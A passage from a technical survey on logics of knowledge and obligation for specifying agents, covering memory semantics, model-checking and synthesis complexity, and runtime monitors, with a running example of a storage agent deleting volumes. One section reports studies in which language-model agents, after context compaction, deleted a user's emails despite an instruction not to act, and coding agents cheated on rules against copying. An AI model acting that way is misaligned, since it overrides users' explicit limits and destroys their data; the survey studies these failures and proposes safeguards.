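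| after the choice | XKY[all]Xφ | knows that they set off a bomb, but not which | knows that they set off his |
| knowing how | □K◇K[α]Xφ | doesn't know how to set off a bomb | knows how |

Knowing how to bring φ about means knowing, whatever one chooses, that one has a choice by which one would knowingly do so. The formula for that choice is the one for knowingly seeing to it that φ, applied to the next moment.

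Knowledge before the choice implies knowledge during it, which implies knowledge afterwards if agents don't forget. The converse fails, so an agent can find out too late what it has done. The storage agent may learn from a user's complaint that it destroyed data, but that doesn't mean it deleted the data knowingly.

### Degrees of blame

Broersen originally developed a logic of "knowingly doing" to model the degrees of culpability that courts recognise. The title of his 2011 paper refers to "modes" of *mens rea*, the legal term for the mental element of a crime. For the storage agent, the language distinguishes at least three cases, where d stands for "data are lost".

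- K[α]d: the agent knowingly destroys data, for instance by deleting a volume that the monitor has just reported in use.
- [α]d ∧ ¬K[α]d ∧ ◇K[α]¬d: the agent destroys data without knowing it, but had a choice that it would have known to be harmless. This is the agent that deletes after one silent check by the leaky monitor, when it could have left the volume alone.
- [α]d ∧ ¬◇K[α]¬d: the agent destroys data and had no choice that it would have known to be harmless. This could happen if the disk is about to overflow and other users' data are at risk.

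The rule "delete only if you know that the volume is idle" treats all three deletions alike. The formulas also fall short, because they don't measure how large a risk the agent took. If the volume turns out to be in use, the middle formula covers deleting after one silent check as well as after ten, although the volume is about a billion times less likely to be in use after ten. Separating recklessness from bad luck therefore also requires probabilities.

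Ignorance is also a poor excuse if the agent could easily have checked, since an agent that never reads its monitor can destroy data without ever doing so knowingly.

### Duties that arise from knowledge

Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan studied how obligations depend on information in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (2006). A physician whose neighbour is ill has no duty to treat him as long as she hasn't heard of the illness. She acquires that duty when his daughter tells her. A hospital can't use ignorance as an excuse for neglecting a patient, because it has a duty to keep itself informed about its patients.

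The subjective ought gives the intended result in the physician's case. Before the daughter comes, the physician can't rule out that her neighbour is well, in which case a visit would waste time, so neither visiting nor staying at home dominates. After the daughter comes, the physician considers possible only moments at which he is ill, so visiting dominates. Similarly, if freeing the disk space has some value, the storage agent has a duty to delete when the reliable monitor is silent.

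If obligation is based on expected value, the duty can arise earlier. When illness is common and a visit takes little effort, the physician ought to call on her neighbour before anyone tells her anything.

The hospital example needs a duty to know, such as "α ought to see to it that α will know whether the patient is ill". One can express this by placing K inside the ought, and express a duty to inform a colleague by placing the colleague's K there. The rule "act only if K φ" can't express either duty, because an agent can satisfy it by not acting.

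### Ought implies can

Many philosophers hold that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. In *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, which originated at a 2020 conference, van Berkel and Lyon (2026) distinguish ten readings of this principle. Each completes the sentence "if it ought to be that φ for α, then ...".

| Reading | Completion | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| logical possibility | it is not also the case that ¬φ ought to be | ¬O¬φ |
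| actual possibility | φ can come about now | ◇φ |
| ability | α has a choice that guarantees φ | ◇[α]φ |
| violability | φ can fail | ◇¬φ |
| refrainability | α can see to it that it doesn't see to φ | ◇[α]¬[α]φ |
| opportunity | φ can come about and can fail | ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ |
| ability and opportunity | α can guarantee φ, and φ can fail | ◇[α]φ ∧ ◇¬φ |
| control | α can guarantee φ and can guarantee ¬φ | ◇[α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ |
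| normative possibility | it ought to be that φ is possible | O◇φ |
| normative ability | it ought to be that α can guarantee φ | O◇[α]φ |

Van Berkel and Lyon show that the ability reading implies the logical and actual possibility readings, while the normative ability reading is independent of all three.

None of the ten formulas contains K. In the coin game where refraining pays nothing, Alpha's duty to win meets even the demanding control condition, because Alpha can guarantee a win by betting correctly and a failure by refraining. But Alpha has no choice by which it would *knowingly* win, so ◇K[α]φ is false. A designer who wants to give an agent only duties it can follow needs this stronger condition, which the subjective ought and the ought by expected value both satisfy.

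### What is missing for practical checking

The main results of these papers are proof systems, which determine what follows from a set of principles in every model. For the logic with expected values, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen report that an algorithm can determine what follows. Their completeness proof for objective and subjective oughts uses models that give each history two scores, one for each kind of ought, and they acknowledge that they have no philosophical reason for this. Van Berkel and Lyon show by example how a failed proof attempt yields a counterexample, but leave for future work an automatic procedure that always terminates.

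A designer usually asks instead whether a particular agent meets a requirement over its whole operation. The three logics with an obligation operator have no temporal operators, so they can't express that an agent should *always* do its duty or should leave a volume alone *until* it knows something. The logic for the stages of knowledge can refer to the next and previous moments but has no obligation operator.

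For a small finite model, one could still check each duty directly from the definitions. The agent's program and its surroundings determine the tree, the choices and, once the designer has fixed what the agent observes, the situations it can't tell apart. But someone has to judge the value of every history, and these values affect the agent's duties. In the coin game, the agent acquires a subjective duty to refrain when the reward for refraining rises from €5 to €10.

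## How much the agent is assumed to remember

The storage agent has so far kept a full list of its monitor's results. With a shorter memory, it may break a rule it would otherwise satisfy, even if the events are the same.

In the earlier example, the monitor breaks after the first check and stays silent from then on. The designer knows about this fault, so apart from the agent's own actions, only two runs are possible.

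| Volume | Start | Hour 1 | Hour 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | no reading | silence | silence |
| in use | no reading | report | silence |

### Kinds of memory

Let o(r, t) be what the agent observes at the moment (r, t). Huang and van der Meyden start from a finite model of the system and build the agent's local states from its observations in one of three ways, shown in the observational, clock and synchronous perfect-recall rows below. The fourth row corresponds to the definition of perfect recall that Halpern and colleagues use, which doesn't require a clock.

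| Semantics | Local state | (r, t) and (r′, t′) look the same if |
|---|---|---|
| observational | the present observation | o(r, t) = o(r′, t′) |
| clock | the time and the present observation | t = t′ and o(r, t) = o(r′, t′) |
| synchronous perfect recall | the list of all observations so far | t = t′ and o(r, s) = o(r′, s) for every s ≤ t |
| asynchronous perfect recall | the same list without consecutive repeats | the shortened lists are equal |
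| bounded memory | one of finitely many memory states | the memory states are equal |

For bounded memory, the designer also chooses a rule u that computes each new memory state from the old one and the new observation, so that m(r, t + 1) = u(m(r, t), o(r, t + 1)). Observational semantics is the special case in which u ignores the old state and returns the new observation.

### A report at hour 1, silence at hour 2

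Suppose the volume is in use. At hour 1 every kind of agent knows this from the report. At hour 2 the monitor is silent. An agent with perfect recall still has the report on its list, so it still knows. An agent that keeps only its latest reading no longer knows whether the volume is in use, even if it has a clock, because an idle volume would also produce silence.

We can compare two rules: "delete only if you know that the volume is idle" and "ask the owner when you do not know either way".

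| Semantics | Idle volume: when may the agent delete? | Volume in use: must it ask at hour 2? |
|---|---|---|
| observational | never | yes |
| clock | only at hour 1 | yes |
| perfect recall, with or without a clock | from hour 1 on | no |

The agent with a clock can use the silence at hour 1 because it knows the monitor still works then. If it delays the deletion by an hour, it loses its permission. Without a clock, the agent can't tell the meaningful silence from the later one.

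Three memory states are enough to match perfect recall here: "no check yet", "no report so far" and "a report". The agent moves to the third state when it sees a report and stays there.

With the leaky monitor, only the second rule depends on memory, because a report settles whether a volume is idle only if the agent remembers it. Degrees of belief also depend on memory. An agent that knows only the time and its latest reading assigns a probability of 0.976 to a volume being idle whenever the monitor is silent, even if there was a report an hour earlier. With a threshold of 0.95, it would delete that volume. With a threshold of 0.99, it would never delete anything, because it can't combine the evidence from successive silent checks.

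An agent with a clock and no memory can know something that an agent with asynchronous perfect recall does not. Suppose another monitor is always silent at the first check, whatever the volume's status, and reliable from then on. If it is silent at hour 2, the agent with the clock knows that the volume is idle. The agent with asynchronous perfect recall never learns this from silence alone, because its record drops consecutive repeats, so any number of silent checks leaves the same record as one.

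An agent with synchronous perfect recall knows at least as much about plain facts, such as "the volume is idle", as an agent with any of the other kinds of memory. This is because if it cannot tell two moments apart, the other agents cannot either, provided that bounded memory starts in a fixed state.

### Laws that link knowledge now and later

An agent with synchronous perfect recall obeys the law

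K X φ → X K φ.

If it knows now that φ will hold at the next step, it will know φ at the next step. The proof is short.

1. Suppose that K X φ holds at (r, t), and take any moment that looks the same to the agent as (r, t + 1). Since the agent knows the time, this moment is (r′, t + 1) for some run r′.
2. The agent's observations in r and r′ agree up to t + 1, so they agree up to t. Hence (r′, t) looked the same as (r, t).
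3. It follows that X φ holds at (r′, t), and so φ holds at (r′, t + 1).

An agent that keeps only the time and its latest reading breaks this law. After the report at hour 1, it knows that the volume will be in use at hour 2, but at hour 2 it doesn't know that the volume is in use. The run with the idle volume, which the agent had ruled out at hour 1, has become possible again, and this can't happen with perfect recall.

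Halpern and colleagues prove that adding this one law to S5 and the usual laws of time gives a complete system for synchronous perfect recall. If agents need not remember anything, the laws of knowledge and the laws of time are complete without any law linking the two, even if the agents have a clock. A designer therefore cannot use the general laws to infer what such an agent will know later from what it knows now, and has to examine the particular system.

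Asynchronous perfect recall lies in between. If an agent knows that φ will always hold, it will always know φ (K G φ → G K φ), but the law for the next step can fail. For example, suppose the agent gets no signal when a check takes place, but knows at the start that the first check will be over at the next step. At the next step it doesn't know that the check is over, because for all it can tell no time has passed. A draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* conjectured that the law with G was the only addition needed in this case, but van der Meyden showed in 1994 that a stronger law is necessary.

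None of this keeps knowledge up to date when the facts change. If users could start using an idle volume at any time, an agent with perfect recall would know at hour 2 only that the volume had been idle at hour 1.

### A finite substitute for an endless list

Perfect recall needs unboundedly many local states in general, since the list of observations keeps growing. A model checker can still handle it by tracking the *information set*, the set of system states compatible with what the agent has observed. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard update, in which the checker replaces every state in the set with its possible successors at each step and then drops those that don't match the new observation.

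With the monitor that breaks, the information set at the start contains two states, one with an idle volume and one with a volume in use. The report rules out the idle state. At hour 2, the only successor of the remaining state has a volume in use and a silent monitor, so the agent still knows the volume's status. A system with N states has fewer than 2^N nonempty information sets, so finite memory is enough to evaluate what one agent knows. With several agents, the checker also has to track what each agent considers possible about the others' information.

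This works because the finite system is given in advance, but with a knowledge-based program it is not. Huang and van der Meyden note that under perfect recall such a program may have no finite-state implementation, even if its tests contain no temporal operators. They therefore restrict their synthesis tool to programs that terminate.

### When the agent's way of observing changes

All these definitions assume that the agent observes the system in the same way throughout. But a user may get a new security clearance, or a sensor may fail. Barrière and colleagues add an operator Δᵒ to a temporal logic with K, where o is a way of observing the system and Δᵒ φ means that φ holds once the agent switches to o.

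The observation record lists each switch in how the agent observes and when it happened. Two histories look the same to the agent if they have the same length and, at every time, the agent couldn't tell their states apart in any of the ways it was observing then. The agent therefore keeps what it learned before a switch.

Their security example has two clearances, 1 and 2, and three possible final states, A, B and C. The secret is true only in B.

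- A user with clearance 1 throughout can rule out C from what she saw earlier, but can't tell A from B.
- A user with clearance 2 throughout can rule out A, but can't tell B from C.
- A user who has clearance 1 until the end and then switches to clearance 2 can rule out both A and C, and learns the secret.

Checking each clearance separately would not reveal this leak. A system with this structure should forbid users to change clearance.

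The same logic can express the requirement that a system of sensors keep detecting faults after one sensor fails. A system may meet this requirement even if it would have been inadequate had it never had that sensor, because the sensor may have supplied the decisive reading before it failed. For example, if we treat the failure of the storage agent's monitor as a switch to seeing nothing, the report from hour 1 still counts toward what the agent knows, whereas an agent that never had a monitor would never learn anything.

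In the version for several agents, all switches are public. If Alice changed her way of observing without Bob noticing, Bob could have false beliefs about what she knows, and K doesn't allow false beliefs. Barrière and colleagues prove that the operator makes the logic strictly more expressive when there are at least two ways of observing, without raising the known upper bounds on the complexity of checking a specification.

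### Choosing a semantics

When an agent bases its deletions on its latest reading alone, the knowledge rule holds in exactly the same systems under observational semantics and perfect recall. If every deletion is safe, Moses's theorem applies to that reading, so the agent knows under both that each deletion is safe. An agent that deletes whenever it sees silence at hour 2 breaks the rule under both, because it also deletes the volume in use.

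The two semantics classify some runs differently. Suppose this careless agent's volume happens to be idle. With perfect recall, the deletion at hour 2 counts as informed, since the full record shows that the volume was idle. But the agent had lost that record and would have deleted the volume whether or not it was idle.

They also differ on when the agent must ask. A specifier who assumes perfect recall never requires the agent to ask after hour 1, so the forgetful agent has no duty to ask, even though it has lost the only reading that could have told it the answer.

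On the other hand, assuming perfect recall shows the most an agent could learn from its observations. With the leaky monitor, K idle fails even for an agent that forgets nothing, so adding memory can't help, and the designer needs a better monitor or a less strict rule. The specification also stays the same when engineers change how much the agent stores. And if the aim is to keep information from an agent, the designer should assume that it remembers everything it observes.

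Weaker semantics describe the agent as built if the designer describes its memory correctly. Under observational semantics, an agent that keeps a log will still bother the owner about a volume that the log already shows to be in use. Sometimes the tool determines which semantics is used. In 2013, according to Huang and van der Meyden, the model checker MCK supported observational, clock and synchronous perfect-recall semantics, while MCMAS, Verics and MCTK supported only observational semantics. With a tool that supports only observational semantics, the user has to add what the agent remembers to the model as an explicit variable.

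Giving an agent more memory can add to its knowledge of plain facts but never reduces it. The cautious assumption is therefore little memory when a rule requires the agent to know something before it acts, and perfect recall when a rule requires that the agent *not* know something.

### Agents that summarise their own past

The choice now matters in practice for agents built on language models, which can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called the context window. When a long task approaches this limit, the agent's software usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary, a process engineers call compaction.

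Most deployed agents also keep a full transcript in storage, as Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context Compaction Theory*, but they work from the summary and whatever has happened since. Each new summary builds on the last. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that, for a session of 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words), making a fresh summary from the transcript for every query would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Such an agent has perfect recall if we count the transcript as its local state, and bounded memory if we count only the text it works from.

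Compaction can also remove the rule itself. In an interpreted system, the agent's program is fixed and only its record of observations can be lost. A language-model agent's instructions are often in the same text as its observations, so a summary may omit both the monitor's report and the rule "delete only if you know that the volume is idle."

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox to review and asked it to suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted no emails in any of the 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when the user sent a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (about 37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

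When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Forgetting the rule therefore explains much of the effect but not all. In the session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

In their larger tests, the summaries preserved only 17% of such instructions on average. Those tests mainly used open-weight models and instructions that the experimenters had inserted into long conversations. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of the users' constraints survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch.

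Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it doesn't need the prohibitions for that. An agent can also recover many requirements by reading its own files, but an instruction to leave something alone often appears only in the conversation.

They also gave frontier models from early 2026 the task of rebuilding a program under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first compaction summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so forgetting can't explain why it started.

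The prompt of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), also calls for constraints and user preferences. A designer can't treat such a request as a fixed update rule u. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), summaries vary more in length and content as the text gets longer, which makes the loss hard to predict.

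The safest model of such an agent includes, for any given item, runs in which a summary omits it. A summary then resembles the leaky monitor. If summaries never invent reports, the agent knows that the volume is in use when a summary mentions a report of use, but it can't conclude from a summary that mentions none that there was no report.

One remedy is to store instructions separately. Wang and colleagues extract the instructions from the conversation and append them to each summary, which preserved over 90% of them. *Memory Management in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Pitoni, 2019) had already used a similar division, in a logic that keeps dated beliefs in working memory and rules in long-term memory. For example, "it is raining at time 2" is a belief the agent may revise, while "when it rains, take an umbrella" is a lasting rule.

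### What would settle the choice

The choice depends partly on what information determines the agent's actions, which can be tested. An experimenter could give an agent the same summary with two different transcripts in storage, only one of which contains a report of use. If the agent behaves the same way with either transcript, its local state is the summary, and the specifier should not include the transcript in that state. If it reliably looks up the transcript before deleting, perfect recall is a fair description.

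Salle and colleagues came close to running this test. They saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve scores on any of three benchmarks, and on one, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. But they measured task performance, not whether the agent recovered a forgotten rule.

The other question is how much memory the rule requires. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest summary of the history that can answer a given set of later queries within a given error is the same size as the shortest message in a communication problem. In that problem, one person sees the history and sends a single message to another, who must answer a query from the message alone.

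Suppose the storage agent must be able to tell whether the monitor has ever reported any given volume in use. With n volumes there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers, so to answer correctly every time, its summary needs n bits. For a thousand volumes this is 125 bytes, far less than the summaries agents already carry.

A model may still fail to write such a summary. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a context containing 15,000 items and told it that later queries would only test whether an item was in the set. The error rate was close to guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such queries, did much better at the same size. So the designer of the storage agent should record the monitor's reports in an ordinary table and have the software show the model the relevant entry before each deletion. The specifier can then assume perfect recall for those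 reports, and for everything else only the memory that a lossy summary provides.

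## What it costs to check or synthesise a knowledge requirement

Perfect recall assumes that an agent remembers its full list of observations, which keeps growing, so checking the specification requires accounting for every possible list. How hard this is depends on the task.

- *Satisfiability*: is there any system in which the requirement holds?
- *Model checking*: does the requirement hold in every run of a given system, which includes the agent's program?
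- *Synthesis*: for a given environment, is there a program for the agent that makes the requirement hold, and what is it?

The requirement "the agent always knows whether the volume is idle" is satisfiable, because it holds in a system that contains only idle volumes. It fails in the system with the reliable monitor, because the agent doesn't know the answer before the first check. No program can change that, so synthesis fails too. Van der Meyden and Vardi recount that early synthesis methods built a program from any system in which the requirement held, and the resulting program could handle only some of the things a real environment might do.

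### Tracking the states that fit the observations

Model checkers handle perfect recall by tracking the agent's information set instead of its list of observations. For example, suppose the owner of a volume may pause for up to two hours or stop using the volume permanently. The monitor reports activity, so it reports nothing during a pause.

| State | Volume | Monitor | Possible states an hour later |
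|---|---|---|---|
| busy | in use | report | busy, pause 1, free |
| pause 1 | in use | silence | busy, pause 2 |
| pause 2 | in use | silence | busy |
| free | idle | silence | free |

The volume starts busy. Each hour, the checker keeps the successor states that match the new reading, and K idle holds if the volume is idle in all of them.

| Hour | Monitor | Successors | Information set | K idle |
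|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | report | | busy | no |
| 1 | silence | busy, pause 1, free | pause 1, free | no |
| 2 | silence | busy, pause 2, free | pause 2, free | no |
| 3 | silence | busy, free | free | yes |

A report at any point resets the information set to "busy" alone. The agent's knowledge therefore changes like an automaton with four states, one for each information set. Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2012), in *Model-checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics*, describe the construction as projecting the system onto the agent's observations and making the result deterministic.

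The checker then pairs each state of the volume with the information set the agent has at that moment, which gives six combinations here. It marks "free" with the set {free} as a combination where K idle holds. K idle can then be treated as an ordinary fact, so the rule G (delete → K idle) is a standard LTL formula. An agent satisfies the rule if it waits for three silent checks before deleting, but not if it deletes after two.

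A system with four states has 2⁴ = 16 sets of states, and one with 100 states has about 10³⁰. But the checker can construct each set as needed, and storing a set of 100 states takes only 100 bits.

### Knowledge about another agent's knowledge

Suppose an auditor sees only a clock, and a rule mentions what the auditor knows about the agent's knowledge. The auditor may not know which information set the agent has, so the checker has to track a set of information sets. With 16 information sets, there are up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such collections. The checker generally also has to record which state goes with which information set, which makes the number larger. If the rule also mentions what a third agent knows about the auditor's knowledge, even the count without this pairing becomes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits.

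Most of these collections never arise in the example. Up to hour 2, no run gives the agent the set {free}, so the auditor knows that the agent doesn't know the volume is idle. From hour 3 on, some runs do and others don't, and the auditor can't tell which kind of run is taking place.

The extra exponential comes only from *alternation*, where a knowledge operator for one agent contains one for another. Nesting K inside K for the same agent doesn't add an exponential, because K idle has the same truth value throughout that agent's information set. Operators side by side don't add one either. For example, if a rule requires that at least one of two observers learn of a fault, the checker tracks one set for each observer.

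### The cost in general

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input. A problem in PSPACE needs memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, and one in EXPSPACE may need exponentially more. A problem is *complete* for its class if it is as hard as any other problem in the class. A decidable problem is *non-elementary* if no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the time or memory it needs.

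Plain LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. Observational semantics adds little, because the checker can evaluate the innermost K first. For each observation, it determines whether φ holds on every path from every reachable state that gives this observation, and then treats K φ as an ordinary fact. With clock semantics, the checker also needs the set of states the system can be in at time t. This set is the same for all agents because they all see the clock, so nesting K operators doesn't produce sets of sets. Model checking therefore stays within PSPACE under both semantics.

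In 1999, van der Meyden and Shilov proved that model checking under perfect recall is non-elementary if formulas may nest different agents' knowledge without limit. In 2019, Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano determined the complexity for each fixed depth of alternation between agents' knowledge operators. Without alternation, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

This last result covers only formulas about the present and future. Many natural rules refer to the past, such as "delete only if you know that nobody has written to the volume in the last 30 days". Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* that model checking becomes EXPSPACE-complete when past operators are allowed, even with a single agent, a single K and no time limits like the 30 days.

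Two histories can end in the same state but have different pasts. For example, one free volume may have received its last write yesterday and another a year ago. The information set must therefore contain pairs of a system state and a record of which past facts hold. With m past operators there may be 2^m such records. For the four-state volume, a set can take up half a megabyte with 20 past operators and 550 gigabytes with 40.

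Bollig and colleagues chose their time limits to isolate this effect. Their operators constrain the distance to the *first* moment something happens, so the logic without K and past operators is in PSPACE. With the more common operators, which accept any such moment, the logic is EXPSPACE-complete even without K.

The table also covers probabilities. Van der Meyden and Patra (2015) showed in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* that some of these checks are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

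| Requirement | Memory assumed | Model checking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| time only (LTL) | none | PSPACE-complete | standard result |
| K, future operators | observational or clock | PSPACE-complete | argument above; van der Meyden and Patra list both as decidable |
| K without alternation, future operators | synchronous perfect recall | PSPACE-complete | Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano |
| K without alternation, past operators too | synchronous perfect recall | EXPSPACE-complete | Bollig and colleagues |
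| K with unlimited alternation | synchronous perfect recall | decidable, non-elementary | van der Meyden and Shilov; Bozianu and colleagues |
| HyperCTL* with past operators | written into the formula | decidable, non-elementary | Bozzelli and colleagues |
| common knowledge together with "until" | synchronous perfect recall | undecidable | van der Meyden and Shilov |
| one agent's degree of belief, no time limit | synchronous perfect recall | undecidable | van der Meyden and Patra |
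| products of probabilities at different times | clock | undecidable | van der Meyden and Patra |

HyperCTL* with past operators is at least as hard to check as the logic with K, because the logic with K can be translated into it in linear time.

These are worst cases. A checker has to handle only the sets that arise, and the four-state volume produced 4 of its 16 possible sets.

### Why probabilities are harder

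A finite system has finitely many information sets, but an agent with perfect recall can have infinitely many degrees of belief. With the leaky monitor, the odds that the volume is idle keep growing with every silent check, so a checker can't list the possible beliefs the way it lists information sets.

Van der Meyden and Patra prove that checking even very simple formulas about one agent's beliefs is undecidable if they contain an operator with unlimited reach, such as "always". The problem is decidable if every operator reaches only a fixed number of steps ahead. A storage provider that replaces all disks after five years could therefore check all 43,800 hours, although the number of possible records may be enormous.

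Clock semantics avoids the growing record but runs into a mathematical problem that has been open since the 1930s. The problem is to find an algorithm that determines whether 0 ever occurs in any given sequence where each term is a fixed linear combination of the ones before it, as in the Fibonacci sequence. The probability that a system is in a given state at time t follows such a rule, so it can be just as hard to determine whether that probability ever exactly equals a threshold. Existing results for a logic of time and probability avoid this by excluding certain threshold values, which can be an arbitrarily small share of all values.

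Multiplying probabilities makes the problem undecidable, and such products come up easily. A degree of belief is a conditional probability, which is a ratio of two probabilities. Comparing the sum of two degrees of belief with a threshold therefore involves multiplying out the denominators, which gives products of probabilities.

A designer can still analyse a particular agent. For the leaky monitor, the short calculation earlier settles the threshold rule for all time. But designers lack a method that works for every finite system.

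### Synthesising an agent that meets the requirement

Van der Meyden and Vardi solve the synthesis problem for one agent with perfect recall. Their algorithm searches for a labelled tree.

1. Each node of the tree is a possible record of observations, and its children extend the record by one observation.
2. The label of a node gives the agent's action there and the states it considers possible, each with the truth values of all parts of the requirement.
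3. Neighbouring labels have to match. For example, if a state is possible at one node, then every state that the chosen action may lead to must be possible at the appropriate child.
4. Whatever a label says about the future must come true on the runs that start from that node.

An automaton that reads infinite trees accepts exactly the trees that meet these conditions. If it accepts any tree, the standard test for this also produces one that a finite machine can generate, and that machine is the agent's program. The synthesis takes time exponential in the size of the environment and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Synthesis from plain temporal formulas is already doubly exponential in the formula's length for an agent that observes everything, so adding knowledge does not increase the worst-case time.

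The same method can implement a knowledge-based program for one agent. Van der Meyden and Vardi translate the program into a formula requiring that the agent may perform each clause's action exactly when that clause's test holds. The algorithm then finds an implementation or establishes that none exists.

A synthesised agent may act in order to know something. In one example, a switch turns itself off at unpredictable times, and the agent sees only an unreliable light that is never on when the switch is off. If the agent flips the switch at every step, the switch can't turn itself off unexpectedly. An agent that knows the switch was on at the start can then work out the switch's position by counting its flips.

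But the program "always flip" needs only one internal state, and an agent with one state can't count. It satisfies the requirement only if we treat the agent as remembering everything it has observed. To make the program itself contain the knowledge, van der Meyden and Vardi give the agent extra actions that announce what it knows, and require the announcements to be correct. A finite program can meet this stricter requirement only if its states keep track of the switch.

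#### Several agents

Synthesis for two agents that observe different things is undecidable even for plain LTL, as Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990, so it is also undecidable when the knowledge operator K is added.

Van der Meyden and Vardi report two exceptions. Synthesis from knowledge-based specifications is decidable in broadcast environments. It is also decidable for hierarchies, in which each agent observes at least as much as the next, provided that K occurs only positively, meaning not under a negation or in the "if" part of a conditional. This condition allows "delete only if you know that the volume is idle" but rules out "delete as soon as you know" and "ask only if you do not know". Designers need K for the last two kinds of rule, so the exception for hierarchies leaves out some of the cases where it would have helped most.

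Approximation is easier when the rule only gives permission. A designer can replace K idle with any condition on the agent's own variables that is true only if the agent knows the volume is idle, such as "four silent checks in a row" in the example above. The agent then sometimes waits longer than necessary but never deletes without knowing the volume is idle. A designer can also use a coarser model that includes some impossible runs, because extra runs can only remove knowledge of plain facts. Neither shortcut is safe for a secrecy rule, because underestimating what an observer knows can hide a leak.

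### What the tools can handle

Model checkers for knowledge and time, such as MCK and MCMAS, take a description of a finite system and a formula and determine automatically whether the formula holds. According to *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025), MCK is the only one of these model checkers that also synthesises implementations of knowledge-based programs.

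The experiments measured MCK's performance on the consensus protocols described earlier, in which agents that may crash must decide at the same time. The formulas specify when the agents have the common knowledge they need, under clock semantics. MCK ran on one core of a desktop processor with a ten-minute time limit.

| Protocol | Agents | Possible crashes | Checking | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
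| FloodSet | 3 | 2 | 0.2 s | 1 s |
| FloodSet | 4 | 3 | 2.3 s | 70 s |
| FloodSet | 5 | 2 | 35 s | 162 s |
| FloodSet | 6 | 1 | 73 s | stopped |
| FloodSet | 6 | 2 | stopped | stopped |
| Counting FloodSet | 4 | 2 | 23 s | 121 s |
| Counting FloodSet | 5 | 1 | stopped | stopped |

Every extra variable adds substantially to the running time. When agents also remember the previous count, checking three agents takes about five minutes and checking four is infeasible. MCK handles the protocol of Dwork and Moses with two agents in under a second but doesn't finish with three. Longer runs wouldn't have helped much, since in early tests many of the stopped cases ran for up to two days without finishing.

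MCK represents sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compressed graphs that can describe a huge number of states if the states have enough structure. Alpturer and colleagues say the method can usually handle models of only 100 to 200 yes-or-no variables. In their models, n agents exchange n(n − 1) messages per round, so the number of variables grows quickly.

Checking small cases can still lead to new results. The unnecessary round in the textbook version of FloodSet showed up with just three agents and up to two crashes. Alpturer and colleagues used the small cases to guess a general rule, tested it on slightly larger ones, and later proved it for any number of agents.

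The knowledge conditions account for much of the difficulty. When MCK checked only that the agents decide correctly and simultaneously, without the knowledge conditions, it verified the protocol of Dwork and Moses for five agents and up to four crashes in 2 minutes and 5 seconds. This check used a different technique, which searches for counterexamples up to a fixed length. Alpturer and colleagues could not apply that technique to their common-knowledge formulas.

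The study doesn't measure the computing time for a simple rule about one agent. Its timings could overestimate that time, because common knowledge is an especially demanding condition, or underestimate it, because clock semantics is a kind of memory that needs especially little computation.

### Monitoring one run at a time

A model checker examines every possible run in advance, whereas a runtime monitor follows only the current run and so needs only one information set at any moment. For a system with a thousand states, that set takes a thousand bits, and each update requires at most one pass through the list of transitions. The monitor therefore avoids the exponential number of sets if the rule concerns what one agent knows about present facts.

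For the storage agent, such a monitor could be a separate program that receives the same readings as the agent, updates the information set, and blocks any deletion while the set contains a state in which a volume is in use. In the four-state example, the monitor would need only a small lookup table.

Bollig defines monitoring for general properties in terms of knowledge. The monitor's verdict is "true" if the observer knows that the property holds of the whole run, "false" if the observer knows that it doesn't, and "?" otherwise. In one example, a system runs normally until either an error or an all-clear signal occurs, and only one of them ever does. For the property "no error ever occurs", the verdict is "?" until one of these events occurs, then "false" after an error or "true" after the all-clear.

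Some verdicts stay at "?" forever. With the leaky monitor, for example, a guard that insists on knowledge blocks every deletion. Model checking can reveal this before deployment. Bollig and colleagues prove that a fault alarm can exist that never goes off without a fault and always goes off within D steps of one if and only if the system satisfies

G (fault → F≤D K (a fault has occurred)),

where F≤D means "within D steps". Their logic writes D as a binary number, so a limit of a million steps takes up 20 digits in the formula, compared with a million nested "next" operators in LTL.

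A monitor for a knowledge rule also needs a model of the system, because runtime verification works without one only for trace properties. If the model omits a way for the volume's monitor to fail, the guard will approve deletions that it should block. The guard also doesn't show what would have happened in other runs, so a long record without blocked requests doesn't establish that the agent follows the rule.

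### Which requirements are affordable today

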